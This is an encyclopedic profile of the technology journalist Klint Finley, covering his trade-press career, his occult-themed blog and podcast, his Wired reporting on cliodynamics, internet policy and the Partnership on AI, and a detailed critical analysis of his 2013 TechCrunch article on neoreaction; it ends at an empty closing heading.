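# Klint Finley: technology journalist at ReadWriteWeb, TechCrunch and Wired

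## Who is Klint Finley, and where has Finley worked?

Klint Finley is an American technology journalist who has written for ReadWriteWeb, SiliconANGLE, TechCrunch and Wired, mostly from a home office in Portland, Oregon. Finley later became an editor at GitHub, a company that hosts a large share of the world's open source software. Most of Finley's work concerns databases, programming tools, cloud services and the internet, but the best-known piece, *Geeks for Monarchy*, introduced a wide readership to neoreaction, a small movement of anti-democratic bloggers with some followers in the technology industry. TechCrunch, a news site about start-ups, published it on 22 November 2013.

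Neoreaction, also called the Dark Enlightenment, rejects democracy and equality and favours monarchy or rule by a chief executive. It began in 2007 with Unqualified Reservations, a blog that the programmer Curtis Yarvin wrote under the pen name Mencius Moldbug. According to Wikipedia's entry *Dark Enlightenment*, the movement's aims include a world of authoritarian capitalist city-states that compete for citizens. Some neoreactionaries talked on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI risk that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. The community that grew up around LessWrong and related blogs, such as Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex, calls itself the rationalists. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Neoreactionaries and rationalists overlapped in people and places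 more than in doctrine. Michael Anissimov, a neoreactionary blogger, had been MIRI's media director, but Alexander wrote a very long rebuttal of the movement. Finley's TechCrunch article mentioned both men.

People still cite the article mainly because it came early. RationalWiki's entry *Neoreactionary movement* credits it with bringing neoreaction to attention beyond LessWrong and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is the impression of a volunteer-written site, but the article did spread, and within three weeks a subscriber had reposted it to nettime, a mailing list about internet culture. People also look back at it because of Yarvin's later standing. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings* treats him as an influence on the technology industry's right wing, though more for giving it permission than for giving it new ideas.

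### From IT work to the trade press

Finley worked in information technology before taking up journalism full time. *Klint Finley*, the author page on SiliconANGLE, has a short biography that describes Finley as a former IT practitioner who had written about technology for over a decade, but it gives no employers or dates for the IT work. The biography dates from 2011 or 2012, so the writing must go back to about 2001, roughly as far back as Finley's personal blog, Technoccult. In a farewell post on Technoccult, Finley recalled that blogging there had supplied "the clips and confidence" (clips are samples of published work) needed to land a first job in journalism.

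That first job was probably at ReadWriteWeb, though Finley's post doesn't name the employer. Richard MacManus started ReadWriteWeb, a technology blog, in 2003, when blogs were beginning to compete with the established computer magazines. Its writers covered web companies and the tools programmers used to build on the web. The SiliconANGLE biography lists it as Finley's previous employer but doesn't say what Finley covered or when the job began. The job had ended by August 2011, when Finley was a senior writer at SiliconANGLE.

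SiliconANGLE, founded by John Furrier and Dave Vellante, covers technology for businesses. Finley's stated specialties there were IT services, enterprise technology and software development. The earliest posts SiliconANGLE lists under Finley's name cover deals from August 2011, and the latest cover a laptop that Dell announced in May 2012, so Finley worked there for at least nine months.

*Engine Yard Acquires PHP PaaS Orchestra*, published by SiliconANGLE on 23 August 2011, is a fair example of Finley's work. Both companies sold "platform as a service", in which the customer uploads a program and the provider manages the servers and supporting software. Engine Yard hosted programs written with Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, and Orchestra hosted programs written in the language PHP. Finley got the news in advance and interviewed Engine Yard's chief executive, John Dillon.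 Dillon said that Orchestra's team knew PHP deeply, that many of Engine Yard's customers already used both Ruby and PHP, and that much of the work of running a platform is the same for any language.

Finley closed with a short section on the market. Salesforce.com had bought the platform company Heroku the previous December, Red Hat had bought another, and two smaller firms, DotCloud and DuoStack, had merged. VMware and Red Hat were building services that supported several languages at once. For a manager choosing a platform, this context was more useful than the announcement because it suggested that services tied to one language would soon support others. The report relies heavily on the seller. Dillon is the only person Finley quotes, and there is no customer or competitor to test his claims.

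This sort of reporting was read by people who choose, build and run software inside companies, and Finley sometimes put their interests ahead of the vendors'. When Splunk, which sells software for searching computer logs, went public in April 2012, Finley wrote about the company's origins and also published a list of more than eight alternatives to its product. In another SiliconANGLE post that spring, under a headline that called cybercrime "grossly exaggerated", Finley questioned a widely repeated estimate that it caused $100 billion of damage a year. Finley traced the number to a remark by an official of the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe, reported by New Scientist in 2008, and asked where the money was supposed to be going.

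Finley had often warned readers about vendor lock-in, where a customer finds it too costly to leave a supplier, but also covered the technology executive Matt Asay's suggestion that lock-in might be the least of a chief information officer's worries.

By then much of Finley's writing appeared in DevOpsAngle, a section of the site about DevOps, the practice of getting software developers to work together with the people who keep the software running. The section's most popular post until then was Finley's report on Project Sputnik, Dell's experimental Linux laptop for programmers. The post drew 181 comments on the forum Hacker News within about a day, and Dell collected 40 suggestions on its own feedback site. Finley's follow-up argued that no single laptop could suit every developer. The readers of these specialized posts were largely Hacker News users, and Finley would later report that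 neoreactionaries were turning up on that forum.

Trade reporting of this kind puts a journalist close to the companies in the news. In autumn 2011 Finley helped judge a programming contest run by Box, a file-storage company, and then reported the winners. While covering Box's first user conference live, Finley told SiliconANGLE readers that Motorola was giving attendees free Xoom tablets, and that it was not yet clear whether the press would get them too. Finley rightly disclosed both connections in the posts.

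### TechCrunch, Wired and GitHub

Finley was writing for both TechCrunch and Wired at the same time in 2013. That summer, Finley wrote for TechCrunch about *The Distraction Addiction*, Alex Soojung-Kim Pang's book on using technology without letting it scatter one's attention. In September, Finley pointed blog readers to "my latest for Wired", a report on researchers who used historical data to argue that war, more than agriculture, gave rise to complex societies. About two months later, TechCrunch published "Geeks for Monarchy", Finley's article on neoreaction and most famous piece for the site. The bylines don't show whether Finley was on staff or freelance at either publication, or when Finley started at each.

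Finley worked for Wired for years. In 2016 Finley interviewed the writer Damien Williams for Wired about the ethics of AI, twice according to Williams's account on Technoccult. In March 2017 Finley appeared on a Los Angeles radio programme to discuss the vote in Congress to repeal internet privacy rules. The station, KCRW, describes Finley on its guest page as "Reporter for Wired". When and why Finley left Wired is less clear.

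By mid-2022 Finley was at GitHub, working on The ReadME Project, the company's publication about the people who make open source software and how they work. Plushcap (2022), a site that summarises company blogs, has an entry from around the end of June about an article in which Finley, "of The ReadME Project", interviewed developers who had gone from writing code alone to looking after a community of contributors. *The ReadME Project*, a post on GitHub's blog, named Finley and Mike Melanson as the project's senior editors.

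According to the same post, they were editing features on questions such as why the programming language Java remains so popular, guides to finding a first job in software, and a podcast on which the two editors would discuss the longer stories. Finley had covered similar subjects at SiliconANGLE, but the publisher was now GitHub, itself a large presence in the field its publication covered. The announcement gives no start date for Finley's editorship, and the end date is also uncertain.

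Finley's most recent work appears to be for Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring other software. Dynatrace's *Klint Finley's articles* lists five posts on the company's blog. Two appear among Dynatrace news from an Amazon conference in late 2025. The newest, from about February 2026, reports that Dynatrace employee Adriana Villela had become a community manager for OpenTelemetry, an open source project for collecting data on how software behaves (Dynatrace, 2026). The author page gives no biography or job title, but this is very likely the same person, because the name is uncommon and the subjects match very well. For example, one of the five posts is about AI in chaos engineering, the practice of breaking parts of a system on purpose to see whether the rest keeps working, and in 2012 Finley covered Netflix's plan to release Chaos Monkey, the program that made the practice famous.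 It is unclear whether Finley is an employee or a contractor at Dynatrace.

### The unpaid work

Finley started the website Technoccult around 2000, before any of the paid jobs, and continued it alongside them. It was modeled on Disinfo, a website about conspiracies and suppressed news, but with more arts and culture. Finley admitted in the farewell post to caring little about the occult at the time and choosing the name because it sounded "cybergoth". Finley then learned that the word appeared in *The Invisibles*, a comic by Grant Morrison, which led Finley to read the comic and then explore chaos magic, a loose modern form of occult practice that treats belief as a tool one can pick up and put down.

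The blog mixed links, commentary and long interviews. In June 2010, Finley interviewed David Pescovitz, an editor of the blog Boing Boing, about his lifelong interest in the strange (Finley, 2010, *Boing Boing's David Pescovitz*). Another interview, with the programmer Jim Peters, combined occult and technical subjects. Peters had written a free program that generates binaural beats, pairs of slightly different tones, one for each ear, which some people believe can alter the listener's state of mind. Finley drew out the story of a licensing dispute over the program. A company called I-Doser had built a commercial product on Peters's code but hadn't published its changes, although the open source licence required it to, and Peters settled for $1,000 and a link. Finley was plainly drawn to fringe ideas, but also checked some of them and reported it when they failed. In the same interview, Finley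 recalled testing with some college classmates whether the "intelligence enhancement" setting on a sound-and-light machine raised scores on a Mensa test. They found no statistically significant effect.

Finley's interest in the occult also led to involvement in PDX Occulture, a Portland group, and EsoZone, a gathering there for people who shared that interest. By 2013, EsoZone had ended and a new event, Weird Shift Con, had replaced it. Finley attended Weird Shift Con and showed work at its gallery but had no part in organising it. Finley also recorded noise music under the name Psychetect.

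By the summer of 2013, Finley was hosting the podcast Mindful Cyborgs with Chris Dancy. It was about how constant connection and measurement affect people's minds, and its guests included Pang, the anthropologist Amber Case and Vincent Horn, co-founder of a community called Buddhist Geeks. The podcast sometimes turned to politics. That summer, during a strike on the Bay Area's BART trains, the head of a software company proposed paying the workers whatever they wanted and then automating their jobs. In a response from the podcast that appears on Technoccult, Finley said the remark carried a disturbing suggestion that people outside the technology industry did not deserve a living wage. A few months later, "Geeks for Monarchy" raised the same worry about how technology workers saw everyone else.

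In 2013, an interviewer from KZSU, Stanford University's radio station, asked Finley more or less what joined all these projects. Finley answered that the purpose had always been to "engage with other people in a way that's meaningful for both of us", and that the only thing the projects had in common was "a general interest in thoughts and thinking and consciousness". Psychetect was an attempt to express in sound the mental states that Finley could not describe in words, while the podcast was about what it feels like to think when one is always online and always being measured. Finley hedged the answer with several "I guess"es, and it sounds like a pattern noticed afterwards. It fits the podcast and the music well, but Technoccult less well, because by then the blog covered almost anything.

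Finley came to think that Technoccult had strayed too far from its subject. In the farewell post, which is undated but refers to events of 2015, Finley compared the blog to a Sports Illustrated that had given up sport to cover everything else, and mentioned a recent topic, the environmental impact of almonds. Journalism had left Finley less time for the blog, and the interest in the occult had faded. Finley considered closing the site but handed it to Damien Williams, who had written about magic and technology for years. Williams announced the change on his own site, A Future Worth Thinking About. Finley planned to concentrate on journalism and the podcast, and to research a book on code literacy. The following year, Finley called Williams when Wired needed someone to comment on the technology companies' new partnership on AI ethics.

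## What did Finley report on at Wired, and what did the coverage say about AI?

Finley's subjects at Wired included AI, open source software, internet policy and attempts to study history with mathematics. Finley wrote two articles on the last of these in 2013, the year "Geeks for Monarchy" was published.

### Predicting history from data

The first, in April 2013, was about Peter Turchin, a professor at the University of Connecticut, and cliodynamics, the field he founded. Its researchers build mathematical models of why societies grow or collapse, then test them against historical data. Finley shared the story's opening on the Technoccult blog in *Mathematicians Predict the Future With Data From the Past* (2013). It compares Turchin to Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's Foundation novels who foresees the fall of a galactic empire. Turchin told Finley that he and his colleagues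 start with the questions historians have always asked, such as why civilizations collapse. Unlike other historians, they use mathematics to answer them.

Turchin forecast that, unless something changed, a wave of widespread violence, including riots and terrorism, would arrive in about 2020. *Statistical methods may reveal cycles of history* (2013), Physics Today's short account of Finley's story, explains some of the reasoning. Turchin and his colleagues believed they had found a cycle of instability lasting about 100 years, which they attributed to long-term demographic trends. They fitted a model to one set of records and then compared it with records from other periods and cultures, an important check because a model with enough adjustable parts can fit almost any single history.

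Finley also reported a rival theory from researchers at the New England Complex Systems Institute, whose model of political violence had one variable, the price of food. They accepted that people air many other grievances once violence begins, but thought food prices were the main trigger. They predicted large food riots from around October 2013, which readers could check within months, while Turchin's forecast would take seven years to check.

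In 2020, Big Think said Turchin's prediction seemed "spot on", citing the pandemic, the unrest over police brutality and the chaotic state of American politics. The unrest should count in the prediction's favor, but the pandemic shouldn't, since a model of social cycles can't predict a new virus. Even so, one correct date is weak evidence for a whole method.

On Technoccult, Finley linked to the academic papers and recommended reading them before the Wired article. Finley had questioned this kind of work in an earlier Technoccult interview with Kyle Findlay, a market researcher in Cape Town who called himself a "social physicist", asking whether it was dangerous to apply models designed for physical systems to human behaviour. Findlay agreed that it was, saying "you will always be at least slightly wrong". Findlay compared crowds to other complex systems, in which small differences at the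 start can lead to very different results.

Finley wrote about Turchin again in September 2013, when Turchin and his colleagues published a paper on how large states arose. According to the standard theory, people invented farming about 10,000 years ago, and the surplus food freed some of them for other work, including government. Turchin thought this didn't explain why societies took on the expense of the bureaucrats that large states need. He argued that competition between societies, which historically meant war, drove them to do it.

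The headline, "Data Geeks Say War, Not Agriculture, Spawned Complex Societies", was blunter than the story, in which Finley described the farming theory as "wrong, or at least incomplete". Finley added on the blog that the paper didn't prove war was older than agriculture but did challenge some ideas about the origins of war.

### Broadband, net neutrality and privacy

Finley's reporting on internet policy covered broadband providers and the rules they had to follow. Two sets of rules from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) were in dispute in 2017. The 2015 net neutrality rules barred providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic and from charging websites for faster delivery. The 2016 privacy rules required providers to get a customer's permission before using or sharing sensitive information, such as browsing history.

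To impose net neutrality, the FCC had classified broadband as a telecommunications service, like the telephone. This put providers outside the authority of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices privacy at most American companies, so the FCC wrote its own privacy rules.

In March 2017 Congress voted to repeal the privacy rules. Finley discussed the repeal on KCRW's *Press Play with Madeleine Brand* on the day the House voted. The Senate had already approved it, and President Trump signed it the following week. Supporters thought it unfair to hold internet providers to stricter rules than Google or Facebook, which also collect data on what people do online. Opponents replied that people can avoid a website more easily than they can change provider, since many households have only one or two to choose from. KCRW's summary of the segment covers the bill's progress and attributes no opinion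 to Finley.

The FCC repealed the net neutrality rules that December. It restored them in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

### Who looks after free software?

In April 2020 Finley profiled OBS Studio, an open source program for recording and streaming video. Lockdowns had just moved meetings, lessons and performances online, so many people needed such software.

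OBS Project's *New Ways to Support OBS Development*, an earlier appeal for help, gives the program's history. Lain Bailey began it as a small side project to stream the computer game StarCraft 2, and volunteers joined in. About six years after the first release, hundreds of thousands of people were using OBS every day. Some still streamed games, but others broadcast conferences, sports competitions and school announcements. Large studios with big budgets also used the software for free.

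A few months after Finley's profile, Hanselman (2020) interviewed the lead developer in *How the OBS Project changed video forever* and described another influx of users, who used OBS to improve their calls on Skype, Teams and Zoom. New users bring a project like this bug reports and requests for help, but not necessarily money or programmers.

### The Partnership on AI

Finley covered the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016 in "Tech Giants Team Up to Keep AI From Getting Out of Hand". Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the new nonprofit that day. DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, also helped set it up. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, reported that one of the partnership's aims was to "advance public understanding" of AI.

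Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI, and Mustafa Suleyman, head of applied AI at DeepMind, who were both behind the Partnership, explained it at a press briefing. Finley reported remarks by both, in passages that Damien Williams quoted on his site, A Future Worth Thinking About. LeCun wanted a discussion that reached beyond the rather small world of AI researchers. Finley gave three recent examples of what could go wrong without such a discussion. A chatbot had repeated racist phrases it learned on Twitter, an AI beauty contest had rated black people less attractive than white people, and, more seriously, a system for estimating the risk that someone would commit a crime appeared to be biased against black people.

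The hope was that a more diverse group would catch such faults before an AI system reached the public. Finley presented this as the reasoning behind the plan ("the thinking goes") and didn't endorse it.

Finley argued that a large group with many stakeholders would find it hard to agree on ethical principles, and that even if it did, it would have no way to make sure anyone followed them. One of the Partnership's tenets was to oppose uses of AI that would violate international conventions or human rights, but Suleyman said enforcement was not the organization's objective.

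That description is more modest than the one in DeepMind's *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, where Suleyman (2016) called for "new models of open collaboration and accountability". The two statements are just about compatible, because a body with no power to punish its members can still publish standards, and journalists, customers or governments can then hold companies to them. Five competitors also probably wouldn't have joined a body that could penalise them. Still, Finley had found the weak point, because any pressure on a company that broke its word would have to come from outside the Partnership.

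Finley also interviewed Williams for the article. Williams wrote on his site that he was "trepidatious about the potential implementations", as he had said in the piece, but was glad that more people were willing to have the discussion. Finley had talked to him earlier in 2016 for Wired's special issue on AI. Williams said both conversations were about machine intelligence, ethics and algorithmic bias, the tendency of some software to treat one group of people worse than another, often because it learned from data that reflect existing prejudice. Williams was part of Finley's circle, having succeeded him at Technoccult.

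"Getting out of hand" could also mean that people lose control of a very capable AI system. Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, aims in part to prevent this. Some people who worried about this danger had ties to the Partnership. In *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*, Conn (2016) welcomed the Partnership on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. Conn noted that Francesca Rossi of IBM, one of the Partnership's leaders, was on the institute's scientific advisory board.

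Finley's three examples were all about bias in existing systems, though, and the complaint about enforcement was about whether companies can regulate themselves. The same complaint could apply to loss of control, since a promise to contain a powerful system also means little if nobody enforces it. But it would be a guess to say that Finley held that view, or any view about how likely loss of control is.

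### Writing about AI for GitHub

Finley's later work on AI was mostly about what programmers and scientists could do with it. GitHub's *This month on The ReadME Podcast* (2023) introduces an episode in which Finley talked to J. Luc Peterson, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The laboratory had recently achieved ignition, the point at which a fusion reaction releases more energy than lasers deliver to start it. Peterson explained how open source software had contributed, along with supercomputers and AI.

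Plushcap lists Finley as the author of GitHub's *How developers spend the time they save thanks to AI coding tools*, which probably dates from late 2024. Nearly all the respondents to a GitHub survey had used such tools at some point, and the vast majority said the tools made it easier to write better and more secure code. Finley also cited a 2023 survey of JavaScript programmers in which only 18% did not regularly use an AI coding tool. Chrissy LeMaire, who co-wrote a book on generative AI for IT workers, told GitHub that language models were transforming how she worked.

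The surveys are good evidence that programmers had adopted the tools, but weaker evidence about quality and security, because programmers may be wrong about their own code. GitHub also had a commercial interest in the results, since it sells Copilot, one of the tools.

Finley wrote about AI models in GitHub's *Open source AI is already finding its way into production*. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source, dates the piece to 28 January 2025. Finley described models from DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral as "open, or at least less-proprietary". People can generally download these models and run them on their own machines, but the licence determines whether they may also study and change them.

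GitHub surveyed 2,000 people on software teams at companies in the United States, Germany, India and Brazil, and nearly all had experimented with open source AI models. Finley noted that the survey didn't ask specifically about language models, so some people may have had older kinds of machine learning in mind. He also noted that it took place before the Open Source Initiative published its definition of open source AI.

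The arguments for these models came largely from the people Finley interviewed. Idan Gazit, the head of GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, said that small models cost less to run, work on more devices and are easier to customise. Hamel Husain, a consultant and former GitHub employee, said that open models do best on narrow tasks. A company had hired him to turn its customers' plain-English questions into its own query language, which was so rare that a general model had seen few examples of it. Husain trained one of Mistral's models further on this task. The company could also keep control of its data without relying on an outside provider.

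The queries also had to be valid. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or piece of a word. A programmer can supply a grammar for the output and block every token that would break it. The result then always has the right form, though it may still be the wrong query. Rémi Louf and Brandon Willard built a tool called Outlines for this sort of problem after they struggled to get well-structured data out of ChatGPT. Both had worked on compilers, which translate code for a computer to run, and they noticed that getting structured output was a similar problem. Louf told Finley that some very large companies were using Outlines, but he couldn't name them.

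Finley expected large and small models to keep improving and to benefit from each other. Louf went further and predicted "another open source revolution". He had founded a start-up around Outlines, so his prediction was partly about his own business.

The drawbacks Finley listed were practical. A company that builds on an open model has to spend time on its prompts and may have to run its own servers, which takes more engineering work than paying for access to someone else's model. AI safety researchers worry that once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall them and users can train away its safeguards. Defenders of open models reply that outsiders can inspect them and that they keep a few companies from controlling the technology. Finley didn't discuss that dispute or AI alignment.

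## How did Finley come to write about neoreaction, and what did the article say?

Finley never explained the decision to write about neoreaction, but the Technoccult blog provides a fairly good record of what led to it. The first relevant post is about Nick Land, a British philosopher who had become one of the movement's main writers. The post is undated, but it appears below Finley's September 2013 item on Peter Turchin on a page that runs from newest to oldest, so Finley probably wrote it at least two months before "Geeks for Monarchy" came out.

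In the post, Finley quoted a former student's memories of Land in the 1990s. New undergraduates had heard that Land claimed to be an android sent from the future to end human security. In person he was polite, bought the drinks and sometimes clambered over the chairs while he lectured. Finley also linked to Simon Reynolds's 1999 article about Land's research group, whose members thought people should speed up capitalism instead of resisting it. In his own essays, Land took obvious pleasure in the idea that capital and technology would sweep away politics, tradition and eventually human beings.

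Finley wrote that many of Land's students later gave this up, but that Land had followed "that neoliberal reality tunnel to its (il)logical conclusion: neo-reaction". A "reality tunnel" is the set of beliefs through which someone sees the world. The phrase comes from Timothy Leary and Robert Anton Wilson, writers popular in the occult circles Finley knew. As far as the blog shows, Finley first wrote about neoreaction as the latest turn in a strange philosopher's career, and only later as a story about the technology industry.

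Other posts from those weeks were about people the new economy had left behind. One quoted a teacher whose students were willing to work but worn out from constantly looking for it. Another shared Tim Maly's mock list of "radical" life-extension technologies, which began with clean water and sanitation. Finley probably thought neoreaction was worth an article because it involved both his interest in fringe ideas and his worry about who benefits from technology, though this is an inference.

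On Technoccult, Finley introduced the article as "my latest column for TechCrunch", about "one of the weirdest political subcultures on the web", and linked back to the post on Land. Finley also tagged the Technoccult post "race", although the article's opening paragraphs, which it reproduced, don't mention race. Older posts with that tag covered racism in the Tea Party (a conservative protest movement) and the overdiagnosis of schizophrenia in black men in the 1960s.

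In those opening paragraphs Finley said that neoreactionaries welcome the effects of technology and capitalism, and want to bring back both kings and old-fashioned gender roles. Finley was careful not to overstate their numbers, writing that they "aren't exactly rampant in the tech industry" and held a "small, minority world view". Finley thought they were worth writing about because their view "shines some light on the psyche of contemporary tech culture", which is much harder to show than what a few bloggers believe.

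### Kings and chief executives

The article traced the movement to Curtis Yarvin's blog. Yarvin first called his position "formalism". He thought that uncertainty about who really holds power causes political conflict and war, and that the remedy is to make power a kind of property with a known owner. Finley credited the libertarian blogger Arnold Kling with the name "neo-reactionary". Yarvin had used the term in passing in 2008, according to *Neoreactionary movement*, but Kling was the first to apply it to the whole movement, in 2010.

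Yarvin wanted to turn countries into companies, with shareholders who could appoint and dismiss a chief executive with total power. Michael Anissimov's ideal was closer to a traditional aristocracy. Finley mentioned such differences, but the headline reduced them to monarchy. Six days after the article appeared, the neoreactionary blogger Anomaly UK complained in *Failure Modes of Monarchy* (2013) that outside websites had "rather overstated the importance of monarchism" because they had come to the subject through Anissimov and Scott Alexander. The blogger didn't name TechCrunch, but the description fits Finley's article well. The complaint is more believable because the blogger was a monarchist and had no reason to play monarchy down.

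Finley quoted Anissimov on the economic case against democracy. Anissimov argued that "demotist" systems, those that claim to rule in the name of the people, including both democracy and communism, have more recessions, carry more debt and waste more than aristocratic ones.

Finley drew mainly on Alexander for criticism of these ideas. Alexander had published *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013) on Slate Star Codex a month earlier. It was 30,000 words long, by Alexander's count in Astral Codex Ten's *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, so Finley could use only a little of it. One of Alexander's objections was to the word "demotist", which puts Stalin's Soviet Union in a class with modern Britain. He compared this to putting mice and elephants in a class of "eargreyish" animals, meaning grey ones with large ears, and then reasoning that because elephants are enormous, eargreyish animals are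 enormous, so a mouse must be bigger than a grizzly bear.

Alexander also answered Anissimov's point that Austria-Hungary's economy had grown by 1.76% a year, compared with 1% in Britain. He said that poor countries often grow faster because they have more catching up to do, and that Austria-Hungary was barely a third as urban as Britain. It wasn't especially stable either, since the financial panic of 1873 began there.

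Finley took from Alexander the argument that kings were seldom secure enough to rule as neoreactionaries hope. Neoreactionaries think a secure king can plan for the long term because he has no need to bribe voters or terrorise his subjects. Elizabeth I's family faced six rebellions in two generations, and only about thirty of eighty-four Roman emperors died of anything like natural causes. A ruler who can lose power only by dying has more reason to fear rivals than a president who can retire. Elections also give everyone the same rule for deciding who governs, and they give opponents an alternative to raising an army.

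Alexander pointed out that the American presidency had changed hands forty-three times without a violent dispute. This was a little generous even in 2013. He counted the Civil War as a regional secession, but the first states seceded because Abraham Lincoln had won an election. The attack on the Capitol in January 2021 weakened the example further. A defender of monarchy on LessWrong objected that Alexander had cherry-picked his cases and needed a much broader comparison. That is fair, but the neoreactionaries hadn't made one either, and the many rebellions and succession wars are hard to explain away.

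In March 2014 Alexander added a note to Slate Star Codex withdrawing his support for some of the document. He still thought many of the conclusions were right, but accepted that he had treated all neoreactionaries as if they agreed with Anissimov. Finley's article has the same fault to a lesser degree.

### Exit without a vote

Yarvin's way of protecting residents who couldn't vote out their ruler was "exit", the idea that people should leave a government they dislike instead of voting to change it. He proposed replacing today's countries with tens or even hundreds of thousands of tiny ones, each owned by a company that would ignore residents' opinions. In a passage Finley quoted, Yarvin wrote that anyone unhappy "can and should move".

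The two terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman. As The Advocates' *If you don't like it, you can leave!* explains, Hirschman argued in 1970 that dissatisfied members of any institution can leave ("exit"), speak up ("voice") or stay loyal. He thought these responses could be combined, and in a passage quoted by Cato Unbound, he wrote that voice works better when it is "backed up by the threat of exit". For example, a landlord listens to a complaint more carefully if the tenant could easily move. Yarvin dropped voice and relied on the threat of exit alone.

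In his essay *The Dark Enlightenment*, Land explained why neoreaction attracted disappointed libertarians. He argued that politicians win elections by buying votes with public money, so thrifty politicians lose and libertarians who want a small state can never win by voting. More and more of these libertarians, he wrote, had stopped trying to persuade anyone and were looking for a way out.

Moving is difficult because people have jobs, relatives and languages, and they need somewhere that will take them. The anarchist writer Kevin Carson said people would be free only to choose "which techno-feudal lord to be ruled by". A company with total power might also find it profitable to stop people from leaving, or at least from taking their money with them. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out* that Yarvin's early design depended on people and capital being able to move easily,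 and on a board of directors who could remove the ruler. According to Alexander, Yarvin himself expected a dictatorship without these safeguards to fail in the usual ways.

In his 2013 rebuttal, Alexander had suggested the Congo Free State as a historical test. King Leopold of Belgium ran it as a private business with overwhelming force, and between two and fifteen million people died. Yarvin could reply that the Congolese could not leave and that Leopold answered to no board, but then his scheme depends heavily on safeguards that its ruler would have every reason to remove.

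Finley linked exit to a recent talk by the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, but guessed that Srinivasan would find neoreaction repulsive and noted that exit appeals to people on both the left and the right. Finley was right to separate exit from neoreaction, because someone can want to start a new town or move to a country with better laws without wanting a king.

### Peter Thiel and the start-ups

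The article then turned to people with more money and influence. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, had written in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. He had also backed the co-founder of Yarvin's software company, Tlon, and he funded MIRI, where Anissimov had been media director.

Finley claimed that "a certain set of ideas" was spreading among start-ups, but said plainly that this was not an allegation of conspiracy and didn't call Thiel a neoreactionary.

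Shared funders and former jobs are weak support for that. Thiel funded many unusual projects, and two projects can have the same backer without sharing beliefs. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had no sympathy for neoreaction. Anissimov's old job shows that one neoreactionary had worked at MIRI, but not that he learned his politics there or passed them on to anybody. Finley would also have needed measurements from at least two times to show that anything was "spreading".

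Finley had better evidence in what people said about themselves. Thiel made the remark about democracy himself, and Pax Dickinson, a former chief technology officer of Business Insider, said that neoreactionary thought had influenced him. So a few prominent people in technology did hold some of these ideas. It is harder to tell whether the ideas were spreading at ordinary start-ups, partly because "a certain set" is vague. The claim is quite plausible if the set includes exit and impatience with elections, but very little evidence supports it if the set means neoreaction.

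The rationalists hardly appear in the article. Finley mentioned LessWrong once, spelling it "Less Wrong", as one of the "tech hangouts" where readers might have seen neoreactionaries talking about "Moldbug" and "the Cathedral". Alexander appears only as a critic of the movement. Finley didn't discuss MIRI's work or the risks of AI. The article also got MIRI's name wrong and misspelled another name, which TechCrunch corrected. These careless mistakes don't affect the argument.

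Other writers have made much more of the connection. A critic wrote in Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* that the people around Yudkowsky "intersect with neoreaction somewhat heavily", and noted that the name of Anissimov's blog, More Right, plays on LessWrong. The name shows where Anissimov expected to find readers, but it is little evidence of how many he found. In LessWrong's 2012 survey, only 30 of 1,195 people, or 2.5%, identified as reactionary or as followers of Moldbug. That is probably a larger share than in the general population, but it is consistent with Finley's modest statement that neoreactionaries turned up on LessWrong.

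### The Cathedral and its critics

Finley next described the Cathedral, the neoreactionaries' name for the universities, newspapers and civil servants that, they say, decide which opinions are acceptable. They argue that in a democracy, power belongs to whoever shapes voters' opinions. Professors train the journalists and officials, and journalists inform the public. In their view, all of these groups prefer ideas that give people like them more to do. A planned economy, for example, needs far more experts than a free market. Their similar training and interests keep them in agreement without anyone giving orders.

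The theory makes some sense, since institutions do tend to favour policies that make them more important. But it exaggerates how closed the system is. American conservatives built a successful legal movement partly inside the universities, and its judges have reversed a good deal of liberal law. The theory also lets a believer blame the Cathedral when most scholars reject a neoreactionary claim, and ignore the scholars' reasons.

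This matters most for the claims about race and IQ, which Finley reported as part of the movement's thinking. Yarvin has argued that white people inherently have higher IQs than black people. Neoreactionaries present such views as facts that the Cathedral forbids people to mention, but Finley called them scientific racism. Genes explain part of the difference in test scores between individuals, but a difference between the averages of two groups need not have a genetic cause, because the groups may also differ in schooling, health and wealth.

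Finley then said neoreaction might appeal to "white male geeks" because its bloggers told them both that they were naturally fit to rule and that a powerful establishment was oppressing them. This is a shrewd description of how flattery and grievance can work together, but Finley drew mainly on what the bloggers had published and offered no evidence about who read them or what persuaded those readers. Plenty of white male geeks, including Alexander, read the same blogs and rejected them, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

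Finley then warned that some people in the industry felt persecuted as reporters wrote more about sexism at technology companies, rising rents in San Francisco and the gap between rich and poor. The more they lashed out, the more critical coverage they attracted, which made them feel more persecuted. In a comment reposted on Technoccult around 2010, Finley had similarly asked whether Arizona's new immigration law and hostility to Latinos would cause the kind of alienation that leads to violence.

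As evidence, Finley noted that interest in neoreaction had risen sharply since late 2012, just as the press was becoming more critical of technology companies. This timing is only suggestive, since the two trends may be unrelated. If Finley was right, a long article on a popular technology site would also feed the cycle. The blogger at Anomaly UK called the outside attention "a welcome development".

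The same worry may explain why Finley wanted to try to change neoreactionaries' minds rather than have them fired. Business Insider had pushed Dickinson out that September over offensive posts on Twitter. An employer may have good reasons for such a dismissal, especially if other staff have to work for the person, but it also gives the movement a martyr. Finley ended with a reading list that included neoreactionary writing and rebuttals.

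## How was the article received, and how well has it held up?

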